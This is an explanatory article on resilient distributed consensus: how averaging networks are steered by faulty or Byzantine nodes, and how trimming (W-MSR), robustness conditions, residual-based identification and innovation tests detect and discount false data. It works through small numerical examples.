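# Detecting and discounting false data from peers in distributed consensus and multi-agent systems

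## How consensus by averaging works, and what one false value does to it

Distributed consensus is the problem of getting a group of computers, sensors or robots to agree on a common value when no central unit collects their data. Each participant, or node, holds a number, such as a temperature reading or a clock time, and exchanges messages with some of the others, its neighbours. In one common method, repeated averaging, each node replaces its number in every round with an average of that number and the ones its neighbours sent. A node needs no map of the network and stores little besides its current value. But the method works only if the neighbours send the values the rule produces, and a neighbour that has a broken sensor or is controlled by an attacker may not. Researchers on resilient consensus therefore study how honest nodes, meaning those that follow the protocol, can recognise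 false data and limit the damage. Vehicles that share what their cameras see and language-model agents that compare answers face versions of the same problem.

The problem grew out of fault-tolerant computing. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, traces it to work on aircraft altimeters, which had to agree on a reading even though one might fail. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) starts from two routine tasks, synchronizing processors' internal clocks and settling on one value for a sensor that gives each processor a slightly different reading. It notes that without faults, processors can usually just exchange values and compute some kind of average. Control engineers use distributed algorithms to hold mobile robots in formation and to estimate the state of a power grid, two of the applications listed in *A Survey of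 Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022).

### The update rule and why it converges

In symbols, node i computes its next value as

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(k)

where x_j(k) is the value of node j in round k, and the weight w_ij is the share that j's value has in i's next average. The sum runs over node i itself and its neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, give the usual conditions: the weights of each node sum to one, a node that is not a neighbour has weight zero, and every other weight, including the one a node gives itself, is at least some constant α greater than zero. A simple choice that needs no outside knowledge is equal weights. A node with d neighbours then gives each of them, and itself, 1/(1+d).

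Averaging brings the values together by shrinking the gap between the largest and the smallest value in the network. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the largest value cannot rise and the smallest cannot fall. Suppose that some node r can influence every other node, directly or through intermediaries. In a network of n nodes, this influence reaches every node within n−1 rounds. Each round preserves at least a fraction α of it, so every node's value then includes r's starting value with a weight of at least α^(n−1). Because all nodes share this contribution, the gap is now at most 1−α^(n−1) times its original size. The same argument applies to each subsequent set of n−1 rounds, so the gap approaches zero.

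On a connected network whose links run both ways, every node can serve as r. Where links run one way, one such node is enough, and on a fixed network it is also necessary, as LeBlanc and colleagues report. The weights also need a lower limit, because if they can shrink towards zero, in some cases the nodes never agree.

### Four nodes, one of which always sends 50

Take four nodes, all linked to each other, with equal weights of 1/4. Nodes A, B and C start at 10, 12 and 14 and follow the rule. Node D sends 50 in every round, whatever it receives.

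In the first round, A, B and C each average the same four numbers and get (10 + 12 + 14 + 50)/4 = 21.5. In the second, they get (3 × 21.5 + 50)/4 ≈ 28.6.

| Round | Value of A, B and C | Distance to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 12, 14 (average 12) | 38 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

The distance shrinks by a quarter each round, so after k rounds the honest nodes hold 50 − 38 × (3/4)^k, which approaches 50. D has the same weight as every other node, but the others converge to its value because it alone never moves. In a fully connected network of 100 nodes with equal weights, the other 99 would still converge to a single stubborn node's value, but the remaining distance would halve only about every 69 rounds.

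The convergence argument explains this outcome and offers no protection against it. D ignores its neighbours but still influences all of them, so it is the only possible r in the network, and every node converges to r's value. LeBlanc and colleagues cite earlier proofs of the general result that one node can bring all the others to any chosen value by holding its own value constant.

### Kinds of bad node and kinds of false data

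D is *malicious* in the technical sense, meaning that it departs from the protocol at will but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A *Byzantine* node may also send different values to different neighbours. Suppose D instead sends 50 to A, 12 to B and −26 to C in every round. After one round A holds 21.5, B holds 12 and C holds 2.5. These values add up to 36, as the original 10, 12 and 14 did, so every later round gives the same result. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values, which began at 4, therefore stays at 19. Pirani and colleagues explain that whether an attacker can do this depends on the medium. Neighbours who hear a radio broadcast or watch a robot through cameras all get the same information, but a node with a separate wire to each neighbour can send each one a different value.

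A *faulty* node departs from the protocol unintentionally. It may stop sending, which is the mildest case in Lynch's account, or it may send garbage. Pirani and colleagues distinguish faults from attacks by how the node is selected. A single random fault hits any given node out of n with probability 1/n, whereas an attacker picks the node whose loss cuts the network in two. An unintentional fault can still have a Byzantine effect, such as giving different nodes different values, although Pirani and colleagues say that benign faults produce wrong but consistent data. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a failing unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

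Where the falsehood enters also matters. Pirani and colleagues represent a *false update* as an extra term that the bad node adds to the averaging rule. For D to stay at 50, this term has to be 28.5 in the first round, 21.4 in the second and 16.0 in the third. It shrinks as the other nodes' values approach 50.

A *false starting value* needs no extra term. If D's true reading is 12 but it announces 50 and then averages like everyone else, all four nodes reach 21.5 after one round and stay there. Honest reporting would have given 12. The damage is smaller than before and stops growing, but D's later messages all follow the rule, so a neighbour who checks D's updates will find nothing wrong.

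### Exact and approximate agreement

Exact agreement requires all honest nodes to settle on the same value, while approximate agreement only requires them to end within a chosen tolerance of each other. Repeated averaging normally produces approximate agreement, because the gap between nodes keeps shrinking without reaching zero. The four-node example is an exception because A, B and C all average the same numbers. If the nodes update in synchronized rounds that continue forever, approximate agreement becomes consensus in the limit.

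Agreement alone is a weak goal, since A, B and C also agree at 50. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore also require the honest values to stay within their starting range, here 10 to 14. This keeps a sensor network's result close to what working sensors measured, and it prevents one bad robot in a flock from pulling the rest in an arbitrary direction.

Approximate agreement is possible under looser timing conditions than exact agreement, but it needs just as many honest nodes. Lynch recalls proving with Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no algorithm can guarantee exact agreement in finite time when even one node may stop. Approximate agreement remains possible under those conditions. To show that it needs as many honest nodes, Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If a commander used 1:00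 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", the lieutenants could turn a solution to this looser problem into a solution to the strict one with one further exchange between them. The looser problem therefore needs just as many loyal generals.

### Two limits on what any protocol can do

Pease and colleagues proved that, without signatures, N nodes of which up to F may be bad can reach exact agreement if and only if N is at least 3F+1. According to their paper's publication page, people had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to tolerate a faulty one.

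A case with a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three a traitor, shows why. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. The result extends to larger groups because each of three generals could play the parts of up to F members of a group of 3F. A protocol that worked for the larger group would then also work for three generals, which is impossible.

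Adding a fourth node solves the problem but requires a second round of messages. (In general the protocol takes F+1 rounds, and Lynch and Fischer proved that no protocol can always finish in fewer.) The nodes first exchange their values, and then each passes on what it heard from the others. Each node now has three reports of every other node's value, one direct and two relayed. It records the majority value, or a blank if all three differ. If D sends 50, 12 and −26 to its three neighbours, each of them records a blank for D and can average the remaining values to get 12.

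But if D sends 50 to everybody, they all record 50. The honest nodes then hold the same list, 10, 12, 14 and 50, and its average is still 21.5. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions make all processors use the same input, but a faulty input device may still supply a meaningless one. The median of the list would be 13.

Signatures remove the first limit. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, the lieutenants can show each other the commander's two contradictory orders, both with his signature, and they know he is the traitor. Agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. However, a signature does not show that a reported value, such as 50, is true.

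The other classical limit is on the network's connectivity, which is roughly the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network into separate pieces. To withstand F bad nodes, the connectivity must be at least 2F+1. Pirani and colleagues explain this with a node that must learn a distant node's value through two intermediaries. If one of them alters the value, the receiver gets two conflicting reports and has no way to tell which is correct. A third path that shares no intermediary with the other two breaks the tie. F bad nodes can corrupt at most F separate paths, so the true reports are in the majority if there are 2F+1 paths, but may not be if there are only 2F.

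The four-node network meets both limits for F = 1, with four nodes and a connectivity of 3, but averaging still fails on it. The limits apply to the best possible protocol, and plain averaging does not use the spare nodes and paths. Protocols that do use them typically require either that nodes know the routes through the network or that every node is linked to every other. LeBlanc and colleagues show that if nodes only filter their neighbours' values, the network needs a stricter property, which they call robustness.

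Both limits also assume that a receiver has no evidence except the messages it gets and the identity of each sender. Pease and colleagues describe isolated processors that communicate only through two-party messages. A node that could pose as several would make the count wrong. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether his colleague or the commander is lying because he would receive exactly the same messages in either case. If he could watch the commander's camp directly, the proof would no longer apply to him.

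### What a node can do with a doubtful neighbour

A node can discard the doubtful value for the current round. If A, B and C each leave out the 50, they average 10, 12 and 14 and get 12. In the next round they have to judge D's message again.

A node can instead lower the neighbour's weight, but a low fixed weight only delays convergence to the false value. Suppose the honest nodes cut D's share from 25 to 5 percent and divide the rest equally among themselves. After one round they hold 13.9 instead of 21.5, but their distance to 50 still shrinks by a twentieth every round, so they end at 50. To stop short of 50, they have to keep reducing D's weight, quickly enough that its sum over all rounds stays finite. If they halve it every round, from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16, they settle at about 28.

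The third option is exclusion, which means giving the neighbour zero weight from some point on. This does not undo earlier harm, so if the honest nodes exclude D after the first round, they remain at 21.5. Exclusion also does the most harm when the suspicion is wrong. D might be an honest sensor correctly reporting 50 because it is next to a fire, and the other nodes would ignore all its later values.

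## Discarding the most extreme values: the W-MSR algorithm

A node that cannot tell which of its neighbours is lying can still discard the most extreme values it receives, whoever sent them. This is trimming, and it rests on one assumption: an upper limit F on the number of bad nodes. The Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm of LeBlanc and colleagues, W-MSR for short, applies trimming to networks in which nodes hear only some of the others. In every round, each honest node does the following:

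1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values strictly above its own. If there are at least F of them, it discards the F highest, and if there are fewer, it discards them all. It then does the same with the lowest of the values strictly below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own. With equal weights, a node that has d neighbours and discards R values gives each remaining value, and its own, 1/(1+d−R).

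A node never discards its own value and, as in plain averaging, needs no map of the network.

### The four-node example with F = 1

Nodes A, B and C again start at 10, 12 and 14, and D always sends 50. A receives nothing below its own value, so it discards only the 50 and averages 10, 12 and 14. B and C each receive values both above and below their own, so they discard the 50 and A's 10 and average 12 and 14.

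| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 12.67 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 12.89 | 13 | 13 |
| Limit | 13 | 13 | 13 |

D no longer pulls the others to 50, and any other constant value above 14 would produce the same run. But the honest nodes do not reach their own average of 12. B and C discard A's value in every round, so A's reading never influences them, and the network settles on the average of B's and C's readings.

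The four nodes also converge to 13 if D is honest, even though their true readings average 21.5. Suppose D is a working sensor that starts at 50 because it is next to a fire. As it follows the algorithm, its value falls to 25.3 after one round and 17.1 after two. A node that invents a starting value of 50 and then follows the algorithm sends the same messages, so trimming cannot treat the two cases differently.

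### Where the algorithm comes from

LeBlanc and colleagues trace the method to a 1986 paper by Dolev, Lynch and three co-authors, which introduced the problem of approximate agreement among Byzantine nodes. The 1986 algorithm was for fully connected networks, and has each node ignore the F largest and F smallest values and average a chosen subset of the rest. Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh extended it in 1994 to a family of Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) algorithms.

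An MSR node may discard its own value if it is among the extremes. In the four-node example, A would drop its own 10 along with the 50, and all three honest nodes would reach 13 in a single round. W-MSR keeps a node's own value because that value is known to be correct. It also uses every value that remains after trimming, whereas an MSR algorithm may use only some of them. W-MSR also allows unequal weights.

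### Why the honest values stay in their range

If no honest node has more than F bad neighbours, W-MSR keeps the honest values within their starting range on any network. If an honest node kept a value higher than every honest value, it would already have discarded F values at least as high, so F+1 of its neighbours would have sent values above every honest value. This is impossible because at most F of them are bad. The same argument applies to values lower than every honest value.

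W-MSR also handles a Byzantine D. Under plain averaging, a D that sent 50 to A, 12 to B and −26 to C kept the honest nodes 19 apart. With W-MSR, A and C each discard D's value and average 10, 12 and 14, while B is left with two 12s, so all three hold 12 after one round.

### Why high connectivity is not enough

Staying in range does not guarantee agreement. For example, six honest nodes might form two triangles, with each node linked to one partner in the other triangle. The nodes hold 10 in one triangle and 14 in the other. With F = 1, each node receives only one value from the other triangle and discards it as extreme, so no value ever changes.

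The network has connectivity 3, the classical minimum for tolerating one bad node. It belongs to a class that Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) describe in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*. Networks in this class consist of two fully connected halves, with each node linked to one node in the other half. An attacker would have to remove 50 nodes to split a 100-node network of this kind, yet W-MSR with F = 1 still stalls on it because each node receives only one value from the other half.

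LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a stricter property in two steps:

- A set of nodes is *r-reachable* if at least one node in it has at least r neighbours outside the set.
- A network is *r-robust* if, for every pair of non-empty sets that share no node, at least one of the two sets is r-reachable.

Neither triangle is 2-reachable, so the six-node network is only 1-robust.

One well-placed node per pair of sets may not be enough, because that node may be the bad one. LeBlanc and colleagues show an eight-node network that is 3-robust but contains two groups in which only one node each has three outside neighbours. If those two nodes are malicious and hold their values constant, they keep the groups apart when the others run W-MSR with F = 2. A second definition therefore counts the well-placed nodes. A network is *(r,s)-robust* if every pair of non-empty, non-overlapping sets meets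 at least one of these conditions:

- every node in one set has at least r neighbours outside it;
- every node in the other set has at least r neighbours outside it;
- the two sets together contain at least s nodes that each have at least r neighbours outside their own set.

### What the theorems guarantee

For a fixed network whose honest nodes run W-MSR with parameter F, LeBlanc and colleagues state when those nodes reach consensus within their starting range, whatever their starting values:

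- **At most F malicious nodes in the whole network.** The honest nodes succeed if and only if the network is (F+1,F+1)-robust.
- **At most F malicious nodes among the neighbours of each honest node.** It is sufficient that the network is (2F+1)-robust and necessary that it is (F+1)-robust. For every F there is a 2F-robust network on which the algorithm fails, so 2F-robustness would not be a sufficient condition.
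- **At most F Byzantine nodes in the whole network.** The honest nodes succeed if and only if the network that remains without the Byzantine nodes is (F+1)-robust. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang had proved this for a similar algorithm. A (2F+1)-robust network always meets the condition.

The numbers follow from the trimming rule, under which a node discards at most F values above its own and at most F below. A node with a high value therefore keeps at least one lower value if F+1 of its neighbours hold lower values. If each node may have up to F bad neighbours and the total number of bad nodes has no limit, a node needs 2F+1 outside neighbours to be sure that F+1 of them are honest.

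The highest honest value never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. To prove that robustness suffices, suppose the two limits differ, and consider one group of nodes with values close to the upper limit and another with values close to the lower one. Robustness guarantees that one of the groups contains an honest node with enough neighbours outside that group to keep at least one of their values. That node moves away from the limit and out of the group. In each following round at least one more honest node leaves, until one group has no honest nodes left. Then the honest values are either all clearly below the upper limit or all clearly above the lower one, which is a contradiction.

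In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used Coq, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the theorem on F malicious nodes in total. They found imprecise quantifiers in the theorem's statement and filled in steps missing from the proof.

A fully connected network of n nodes is r-robust for every r up to n/2, rounded up, and no network of that size is more robust. With F Byzantine nodes, the remaining n−F must form an (F+1)-robust network, so n−F must be at least 2F+1. This gives the classical minimum of 3F+1 nodes in total. If bad nodes have to send everyone the same value, a total of 2F+1 nodes is enough. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) simulated 50 nodes, 24 of which were malicious and sent oscillating values. The other 26 still agreed on a value within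 their starting range.

### Choosing F

The honest nodes cannot measure F. Yuan and Ishii (2022) describe it in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* as the operator's level of caution, which can be based on past experience and perhaps a safety margin. The algorithm can fail if F is set too low or too high.

If F is too low, honest nodes average in some bad values. Suppose the example has a fifth node E that is linked to all the others and also sends 50, while F stays at 1. Each honest node then discards one 50 but includes the other in its average, so the honest values again converge to 50.

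If F is too high, honest nodes discard each other's values. With F = 2 in the original four-node network, B discards 14 and 50, which are above its own value, and 10, which is below, so it stays at 12. C discards every value it receives and stays at 14. A gradually rises to 12, so the three never agree.

### The cost in links and in computation

Robustness takes many links. By a result of LeBlanc and colleagues, every node in an (F+1,F+1)-robust network has at least 2F neighbours. Lee and Panagou worked out the fewest two-way links with which a network can be as robust as its size allows. The figures for 30 nodes show how much it can save:

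| Network of 30 nodes | Links | Bad nodes it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 435 | 7 among each node's neighbours, or 14 malicious in total |
| Smallest 15-robust | 323 | 7 among each node's neighbours |
| Smallest (15,15)-robust | 428 | 14 malicious in total |

The saving is about a quarter for 15-robustness and under 2 percent for (15,15)-robustness. With an odd number of nodes, there is no saving for the second kind of robustness, because only the fully connected network reaches the maximum.

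For an odd number of nodes, the construction for maximum r-robustness is simple. In a nine-node network, six nodes are all linked to each other, and each of the other three is linked to any five of those six. This network is 5-robust with 30 links, compared with 36 if every pair were linked. Lee and Panagou tested it with two Byzantine nodes that sent 100 to some neighbours and −100 to others, and the honest nodes agreed. After they removed a single link, the honest nodes failed to agree. These networks have no spare links, so a system whose radio links sometimes fail would need more than the minimum.

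Checking whether an existing network is robust is harder than building a robust one. The definition covers every pair of non-overlapping sets of nodes, and there are about 2.4 million such pairs in a network of 14 nodes and about 100 trillion in a network of 30. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for all networks.

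Designers can avoid the check by building networks whose robustness they know in advance. LeBlanc and colleagues start from a small (r,s)-robust network and add nodes one at a time. The network stays (r,s)-robust as long as each new node listens to at least r+s−1 existing ones. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, arrange the nodes in a ring where each listens to the k nodes before it. The ring is r-robust for r equal to k/2, rounded up, whatever its size. If each node listens to the five before it, for example, the ring is 3-robust and can withstand one malicious neighbour per node.

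Networks like the two triangles also seem to be exceptions. Zhang and colleagues studied large random networks in which each possible link exists with the same probability. As that probability rises, the networks become r-connected and r-robust at the same threshold. This is reassuring for networks that grow at random, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is r-robust.

### Getting by with fewer links

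Nodes can make up for missing links by relaying each other's values. Removing the links A–C and B–D from the four-node example leaves a ring. With F = 1, B now receives only 10 and 14, C receives only 12 and 50, and each discards both values, so the run stalls with A, B and C at 12, 12 and 14. Yuan and Ishii show that a four-node ring is not (2,2)-robust when nodes receive values only from their direct neighbours, but meets a generalized version of the condition when messages travel two hops. They prove that this generalized condition is necessary and sufficient for their multi-hop version of W-MSR.

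Relaying requires a different trimming rule, because a bad node can falsify the values it passes on as well as its own. A node discards the largest group of extreme messages that F nodes could have produced, instead of counting values. In Yuan and Ishii's five-node example with F = 1, node 3 sends node 1 a value of 100 for itself and another 100 as node 4's relayed value. Nodes 2 and 5 relay node 4's true value, 8. Node 1 discards both 100s, since node 3 alone could have produced them. It keeps node 5's own value of 10, because discarding that too would mean assuming that a second node is bad.

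The relaying version is less simple than W-MSR because each node has to know the layout of the network as far as messages travel and identify the neighbour that passed it each message. Digital signatures are one way to identify that neighbour.

LeBlanc and colleagues' conditions for malicious nodes guarantee consensus even when some links exist only part of the time, as long as the network is sufficiently robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds. They simulated 14 nodes, with the best-connected one malicious, and removed about half of the links in nine rounds out of ten. The honest nodes agreed more slowly but still stayed in their range. Lee and Panagou report that other researchers reduce the number of links needed by adding trusted nodes that they assume never fail, or by detecting and isolating bad ones.

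### False values inside the honest range

Trimming offers much less protection against a false value that looks ordinary. In the fully connected four-node example with F = 1, a constant false value from D leads to these results:

| D always sends | A, B and C converge to |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.00 |
| 14 | 13.17 |
| 11 | 11.21 |
| 10 | 10.83 |

D moves the result further from the honest average of 12 by sending 14 than by sending 50. In the first round, C's own value is 14, so C does not treat D's 14 as extreme and includes it in its average.

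D has limited influence here because B and C usually discard one value on each side, but a bad node can do more in other cases. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the malicious node in the 14-node simulation could have steered the others to any value between 0 and 1, the range of the honest nodes' starting values, by starting at that value and never changing it.

This still counts as success by their definition, since the final value lies within the range of honest readings. That guarantee is weak when honest readings differ widely, because an attacker can then choose from an equally wide range.

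The nodes also learn nothing about D from one round to the next. If D sends 50 a thousand times and then sends 13, its neighbours treat the 13 like a value from any other node. Usevitch and Panagou consider it an advantage that no node has to identify the bad ones. A sensor that recovers from a fault regains its influence as soon as its values look normal, and no honest node is permanently excluded by mistake. But Yuan and Ishii point out that a detection method can tolerate the same number of bad nodes on a sparser network. An operator also can't tell from the trimming which node to repair. In the run that ended at 13, for example, B and C discarded the honest A's value just as often as D's.

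## Predicting a neighbour's next value from the known update rule

Trimming filters values by their distance from the others, but a node can instead check a neighbour's value against a prediction. If every node runs the same known update rule, a node that knows its neighbour's inputs and weights can compute the neighbour's next value and compare it with the value it receives. The difference is the residual, and the node treats a residual above a chosen threshold as a sign of false data.

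In the fully connected four-node network with plain averaging, A has the same four values as D, so it predicts that D's second message will be (10 + 12 + 14 + 50)/4 = 21.5. D sends 50 again, which leaves a residual of 28.5.

Residuals also expose some false values that trimming lets through. If D always sends 11, its value stays inside the honest range, but it should have moved to 11.75 after one round, so the residual is −0.75. An honest sensor next to a fire starts at 50 and moves to 21.5 with everyone else, so its residual is zero. It keeps its influence on the result, whereas trimming would remove most of that influence.

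The test can miss D and flag honest nodes if D sends its neighbours different values. Suppose D sends 50 to A, 12 to B and −26 to C. B holds 12 and has heard 10, 14 and 12, so it expects all the others to send 12 next. D sends B 12 as expected, but A has averaged in the 50 and honestly sends 21.5, while C has averaged in the −26 and honestly sends 2.5. B therefore finds no discrepancy for D and large ones for A and C. For this reason, methods of this kind usually assume that each node sends the same message to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. They also need an update rule that every node knows. Without one, a node can still announce its next step in advance so that its neighbours can check whether it takes that step.

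### When a node cannot hear its neighbour's other neighbours

Without the links A–C and B–D, the four nodes form a ring, and each averages three values with weights of 1/3. D should move from 50 to (50 + 10 + 14)/3 ≈ 24.7. A cannot compute this because it does not receive C's 14. When D sends 50 again, A can infer only that, if D is honest, C held 90.

A gets a second clue from B's next message. B averages A's 10, its own 12 and C's value, and sends 12. If B is honest, C must have held 14. Since C sends B and D the same number, A can tell that B and D are not both honest, but not which one is at fault.

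If there is only one bad node, another round identifies it. If C had really started at 90, it would have moved to 50.7, and an honest D would then have sent 41.6. D sends 50, so D is the bad node.

A cleverer D would send 41.6. It could then keep sending what an honest D would send if C had started at 90 and B were lying, and A would never find out which neighbour to exclude. D can do this because it hears C directly and can work out B's values from C's updates.

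### Treating misbehaviour as an unknown input

Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, solve the general form of this puzzle with tools that engineers developed for finding faults in machines. They write the whole network as

x(k+1) = W x(k) + u(k)

where x(k) is the list of all nodes' values, W is the table of weights and u(k) is the list of amounts that nodes add to their correct updates. An honest node adds zero. The observing node does not know u and assumes nothing about its pattern. It uses the messages it hears to work out which nodes must have added something.

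This can fail in two ways. An input is *undetectable* if a fully honest network with different starting values could have sent the observer the same messages in every round. An input is *unidentifiable* if a different set of bad nodes could have caused those messages. The input from the clever D on the ring is detectable but unidentifiable.

Pasqualetti and colleagues use "malicious" more narrowly than LeBlanc and colleagues do. Their malicious nodes send unidentifiable inputs, which in the worst case means that they know the network's structure and current values and work together. Their faulty nodes know none of this and ignore one another, so a D that stubbornly sends 50 around the ring counts as faulty. The two kinds require different connectivity:

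- For every honest node to identify k malicious nodes, the network needs a connectivity of at least 2k+1.
- For every honest node to identify k faulty nodes, a connectivity of k+1 is enough.

The ring has a connectivity of 2, which is enough to identify one faulty node but not one malicious node. B and D together separate A from C, so either can invent values for C that make the other look faulty. On larger networks, if 2k nodes separate an observer from the rest of the network, half of them can make the other half look faulty in the same way. Detecting that at least one of k bad nodes is misbehaving, without identifying which, requires a connectivity of k+1.

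These conditions are sufficient for almost all choices of weights. In the exceptional cases, a small random change to the weights makes the bad nodes identifiable with probability one.

The method needs fewer links than trimming. The six-node network of two triangles has a connectivity of 3, so its nodes can generally identify one malicious node, whereas W-MSR with F = 1 stalls there even if every node is honest. In a fully connected network, a single honest node can identify all the others as bad. The classical minimum of 3F+1 nodes does not apply here because Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that every node sends the same value to all its neighbours.

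### What a node has to know and compute

The saving in links has to be paid for in knowledge and computation. Pasqualetti and colleagues give three algorithms:

| Algorithm | What each node must know | Filters it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection filter | All weights in the network | One | Reveals misbehaviour over time, but can miss an input that fades away |
| Complete Identification | All weights, and an upper limit k on the number of bad nodes | A set for every group of k+1 suspects | Names every bad node after a finite number of rounds |
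| Local Identification | The weights in its own part of the network, a limit on the bad nodes there, and a threshold | Sets for groups of suspects in its own part | Names bad nodes nearby if their false inputs are large enough |

Complete Identification finds the nodes sending false data by ruling out the others. For each group of suspects, the node builds one filter per suspect, which responds to that suspect and ignores the others in the group. In a simulated network of eight nodes, nodes 3 and 7 added random amounts to their values, and node 1 had to consider all 35 possible groups of three. In the group made up of nodes 3, 4 and 7, the output of node 4's filter, called its residual, settled at zero, which ruled out node 4. The residuals of nodes 3 and 7 did not settle at zero in any group.

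The number of groups grows very quickly. With 100 nodes and up to five bad ones, each node would have about 1.1 billion groups to consider and would have to update the filters after every round. Pasqualetti and colleagues say that this can exceed what the nodes can compute.

Local Identification avoids the problem in networks of tightly linked clusters with weak links between them. A node ignores everything outside its cluster and sets its threshold high enough to allow for outside influence. In a simulation with three clusters and one bad node in each, this worked when the links between clusters had weights of at most 0.01 and the false inputs were between 0.1 and 3 in size. The node has to decide early, after five rounds in this simulation, because influence from other clusters builds up and eventually blurs the residuals. The algorithm does not find suitable clusters itself, so someone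 has to do that beforehand.

### What hidden inputs can do

If enough bad nodes cooperate, their inputs can cancel out before they reach an observer. In one example network, two bad nodes add opposite amounts, and node 6 receives nothing unusual. In another, with the right starting values, two bad nodes can add amounts that double in size every round without changing the messages node 3 receives. The bad nodes may need access to every value in the network to do this.

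Hidden inputs that fade away do less harm because they shift the final value by a constant amount. If all nodes have equal influence on the result, this shift shrinks as the network grows. A bad node acting alone has even fewer options. For example, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that once a flock of robots has agreed on a velocity, no single robot can change it without every other robot being able to notice.

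### Repairing the average after a false update

A node need not reconstruct distant values if its neighbours pass them on. Zheng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Average Consensus*, have every node send its new value together with the values it received in the previous round. This is two-hop information, and it allows two checks:

1. Each node looks for its own value in its neighbour's list. If the neighbour has altered or deleted it, the node knows.
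2. Each node recomputes the neighbour's update from the list and compares the result with the value the neighbour sent.

On the ring, D can pass the second check with a value of 50 only if it claims to have received 90 from C. C sent 14, so it catches D with the first check, and D can no longer avoid identification. Nodes can run these checks without a map of the whole network, as long as they know the weights their neighbours use, which they can derive from the number of links each node has.

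Excluding a node does not undo the harm it has already done, so Zheng and colleagues also have its neighbours subtract the error. Their method uses weights that keep the sum of all values constant when every node averages honestly. In the fully connected example, the sum at the start is 10 + 12 + 14 + 50 = 86. When D sends 50 instead of 21.5, the sum rises by the residual of 28.5, and each of D's three neighbours subtracts a third of that, 9.5, from its own value. This takes A, B and C from 21.5 to 12, the average of their starting values.

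When the neighbours exclude a node, they also divide the difference between its latest value and its starting value among themselves, so that the remaining nodes' values add up to the sum of their starting values. For D this difference is zero, because it has always sent 50.

Neighbours tolerate and correct a node's errors below a limit that shrinks each round, so they keep a node with a brief fault but eventually exclude one that keeps interfering. In a simulation with ten nodes and starting values between 0 and 2, the limit began at 5 and fell by a tenth per round. One bad node added errors that swung between −0.5 and 0.5, and its neighbours excluded it in round 24. Another node's errors quickly died away, and it stayed in the network. The nine remaining nodes reached the exact average of their starting values, which an MSR trimming algorithm did not.

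The result is less precise if messages sometimes get lost. A second version of the algorithm uses the average of the errors a node caught to estimate those it missed. In 1,000 simulated runs with a fifth of the messages lost, the true average was 1.152. The trimming algorithm settled on 1.084 on average, and the second version on 1.133. But the second version's variance was 0.0166, so a typical run deviated by about 0.13, which is more than trimming's average error of 0.07.

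The method makes strong assumptions. No two bad nodes may be neighbours, since a bad C would not report that D had altered its value. A bad node could also pass off a false update as a correction for another node's error. To prevent this, the method lets a node make corrections only after raising an alarm, and limits how much its corrections may change between rounds. Zheng and colleagues have to assume that a malicious node either cannot forge the alarm or does not know the limit.

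### Predictions in noisy systems

Many networks track a moving target, such as a vehicle or an aircraft, with noisy sensors, so a node cannot expect a residual of exactly zero. The node usually predicts with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the target's state and of how uncertain that estimate is. The filter predicts the next measurement from a model of the target's motion, then corrects its estimate by part of the *innovation*, the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The less certain the prediction is compared with the sensor, the larger the correction.

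A common test adds up the squares of recent innovations, scaled by their expected spread, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. According to *Quickest Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Distributed Process Tracking* (Baba and Chattopadhyay, 2024), an attacker can evade this test by keeping the statistics of the innovations the same as before the attack. For example, an attacker who reversed the sign of every innovation would push the estimate the wrong way each time without changing the squares.

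In *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks*, Ghods and Doostmohammadian (2025) test innovations with a simpler filter than Kalman's. Each agent predicts its own next measurement. If the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the prediction, exceeds a threshold, the agent discards the measurement and uses the prediction. It then averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates. The agent checks its own sensor before false data can spread, but this helps only if the attacker controls the sensor and not the agent itself.

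The threshold changes with the state of the network. It is the sum of a bound on the agent's estimation error, the largest disagreement between any two agents and the limits of the expected noise, multiplied by a factor that depends on the motion model. In one simulation, an attacker fed large false measurements to agents 5 and 17 from about step 40. The test flagged exactly those two, and the plotted tracking errors were lower than without isolation. In a harsher run, where half of the agents received false data, isolation cut the mean squared error by a reported 65 percent or so compared with an earlier version of the algorithm that only capped the effect of large innovations. The test missed some weak attacks close to the threshold.

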